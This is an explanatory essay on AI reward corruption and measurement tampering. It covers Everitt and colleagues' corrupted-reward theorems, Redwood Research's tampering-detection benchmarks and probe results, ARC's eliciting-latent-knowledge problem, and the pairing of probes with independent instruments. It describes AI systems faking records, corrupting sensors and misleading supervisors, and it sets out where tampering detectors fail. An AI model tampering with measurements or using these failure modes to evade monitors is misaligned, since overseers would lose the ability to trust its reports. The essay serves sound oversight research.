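Some AI systems learn by trial and error which situations, or states, bring the highest reward. An error in the reward signal can then attract the system to exactly the states where the signal is wrong. In Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, one example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. In each state s the robot observes

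observed reward = C_s(true reward)

where C_s stands for whatever the state does to the signal. In most states it changes nothing, but in the shower it turns every reward into the maximum.

If the corruption can take any form, the robot cannot learn what is good. With rewards between 0 and 1, every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The robot therefore behaves identically in both, and its true rewards across the two worlds average one half per step. It can't tell from the observed rewards alone whether showering is worthless and baking cakes valuable, or the reverse.

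Everitt and colleagues proved that even a system that tries to maximise the *true* reward, and knows that at most two states are corrupt, can settle permanently in one of the worst states. The robot learns the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, so it never gets evidence that contradicts a false reward there.

The way out is to let the system learn about one state while it is in another. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state that corrupts what the system observes there:

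| What the system observes | True rewards that remain possible (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|
| Only the current state's reward: 0 in state 1, 1 in state 2 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rewards from each state: (0, 1) each time | (0, 1) |

Both rewards are visible from each state, so any other answer would mean that both states were corrupt. Two states are enough here because their observations agree, but if they disagreed, the system would need a third. Under the general theorem, a system can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. This is the same 2q + 1 bound as before, with states in place of sensors.

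The theorem assumes that corruption depends on the system's current state, not on what it is learning about. That is reasonable for a wet sensor, but less so for an AI that can mislead its human supervisor, because a misled supervisor makes the same mistake in every state.

A system with no other source of information can reduce the damage by pursuing reward less aggressively. Everitt and colleagues analyse a system that picks at random among all states with a high observed reward instead of going to the highest. If at most a fraction f of states is corrupt and there are many good states, its average loss is at most 1 − (1 − √f)² of the maximum reward. This bound is about 6% when one state in a thousand is corrupt, but 53% when one in ten is. A developer could apply the same idea by training a model less hard on a doubtful score, though this would sacrifice some performance.

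### Looking for tampering inside the model

Another approach is to use the model's own information. A model that can predict what the sensors will show may also contain information about whether they will be right. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by a team at Redwood Research, reported the first experiments that tried to exploit this, on four datasets:

| Dataset | What the detector has to judge | Measurements | How they can mislead |
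|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a "diamond" is still in a list after a short program has run | Three checks, of shine, hardness and contents | The program adds decoys or rewrites the checks |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will reach its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions, as predicted by GPT-4 | The AI plans to fake the website and the records |
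| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features that a rewritten version should have if it does | Other conditions can add similar features |
| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | Test results | A faulty program can pass every test |

Each dataset has a trusted set of simple examples, whose measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, whose measurements may be wrong. An overseer might have data like this after checking an AI's simple plans but not its complicated ones. During training, the detector gets no correct answers for the untrusted examples. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples. In 40% of the untrusted examples, all three checks correctly show a diamond, and in 10%, all three show a diamond even though it is gone.

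The team first trained a language model to predict the measurements. It then tried four main techniques, three of which use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity:

- One probe learns to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagree. If one check shows a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered. The hope is that the probe will also recognise interference that fooled all the checks.
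- A "dirtiness" probe looks only at examples in which every measurement is good, and learns to tell trusted from untrusted ones. It relies on fake successes looking stranger than real ones.
- In concept erasure, the team removes the information that all the measurements are good from the internal activity, then trains a probe on the trusted examples.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model itself. It leaves out the overall verdict for untrusted examples in which every measurement is good, since those verdicts may be false.

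The score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond dataset, the disagreement probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper contains conflicting statements about whether these scores are close to that of a probe trained on the correct answers.

A score of 0.93 is useful but far from a guarantee. The team showed how to set a cut-off without knowing the correct answers. The cut-off was meant to let through 5% of the fakes and let through 3.8%. If the detector's outputs for real and fake successes follow bell curves of equal width, then at this score a cut-off that lets through 5% of fakes also rejects about a third of the real successes. Of 400 real and 100 fake successes, about 268 real and 5 fake ones would remain, reducing the share of fakes from 20% to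 about 2%.

### Where the detectors failed

The other three datasets were harder. On the stories, the disagreement probe was again the best technique but was far from perfect. Exclusion fine-tuning did badly there, and some of the simpler methods ranked fakes above real successes more often than not. On text properties, the disagreement probe clearly beat the simple methods but did much worse than a probe trained on the correct answers. On function correctness, none of the four techniques beat the simple methods.

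The last failure is probably the most relevant to AI agents that write software. The model predicted the test results poorly. An ordinary bug also makes a program pass some tests and fail others, so disagreement between tests is not a sign of tampering. The disagreement probe depends on failed attempts at tampering that leave visible traces, and this dataset has none.

Even the success with diamonds may not carry over to other settings. When the team replaced the programs' keywords with meaningless letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests the model had mostly learned patterns in the data instead of understanding the code. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. People had written the tampering by hand, and no AI was trying to evade the detector.

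In 2026, METR found crude alterations by OpenAI's agents in 96 transcripts. These are real examples of the failed tampering that a disagreement probe needs to learn from. But METR found no skilful forgery, so an overseer who trained a probe on these transcripts could not test whether it recognises the forgeries that matter most.

### Why not ask the model?

The Redwood team thinks that just asking a capable model would work on at least some of its datasets. Asking is less reliable when people can't check the answer. People train a model by rewarding the answers they believe are right, and a model could earn that reward by stating either whether the water is safe or what a person who saw the readings would conclude. These answers match wherever people can check them, so the training gives no reason to expect the model to state whether the water is safe when they can't. Researchers call the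 problem of getting a model to do so *eliciting latent knowledge*, where latent means that the model has the information but doesn't express it.

ARC considers a worse possibility, that the model has no usable way to tell the two situations apart. It compares this to an old test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test for a smaller number a if aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a. But so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, because of a coincidence among its factors that the test does not reveal. A model might likewise predict good readings for both treated water and corrupted sensors without computing anything that separates the two. If no efficient way to separate them existed, studying the model's internal activity would not help either.

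ARC knew of no case where such a separation is provably impossible. Mathematicians did find better tests for primes, though only in the 1970s. Still, ARC estimated only about a 20% chance of a general result strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. That estimate is for a guarantee covering every possible system, so a method could work on most real models even without such a guarantee.

### Could reading the model replace independent instruments?

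Reading the model's internals might let people check things that a chlorine test kit cannot, including whether code is secure or whether a summary left out an important document. It could also let them assess a plan before anyone carries it out. The Redwood team argues that reliable detection of tampering would let people oversee quite powerful systems on many tasks, such as running a power plant.

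But the same team's plan starts from "robust and redundant measurements" of what the AI does, and uses the detector to find out when the AI has interfered with them. The detector also depends on outside facts. Somebody has to know that the trusted examples are trustworthy, and the team could tell that its detectors worked on diamonds and failed on programs only because it had held back the correct answers. If a town used one of the methods that ranked fakes above real successes, and had no independent check, it would trust the wrong readings and not find out.

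Work on current models has the same problem. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in 2026 for signs that the model recognised tests, Anthropic had no held-back answers showing what the model had recognised, so the result is hard to score with a number like 0.93. The result is still useful, because the alternative is to judge the model only by what it writes.

The case for using instruments and probes together is stronger than the case for probes alone. ARC suggests hardening sensors until an AI could not corrupt them by accident. Successful tampering would then have to be deliberate, which may make it easier to recognise inside the model.

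A probe could also help the officer choose when to sample. Suppose the AI at the water plant reports false chlorine levels in 2% of hours, and the officer can take 100 kitchen-tap samples. Random samples would hit about two false hours. Suppose also that a probe worked as well as the one for diamonds, with the same bell curves. With a cut-off that flagged 5% of the honest hours, it would flag about two thirds of the false ones. If it worked fast enough for the officer to sample during flagged hours, 100 samples would hit about 21 false hours. The officer should still take some samples in unflagged hours, because about a third of the false reports would be there and the officer could not otherwise tell how many the probe was missing.
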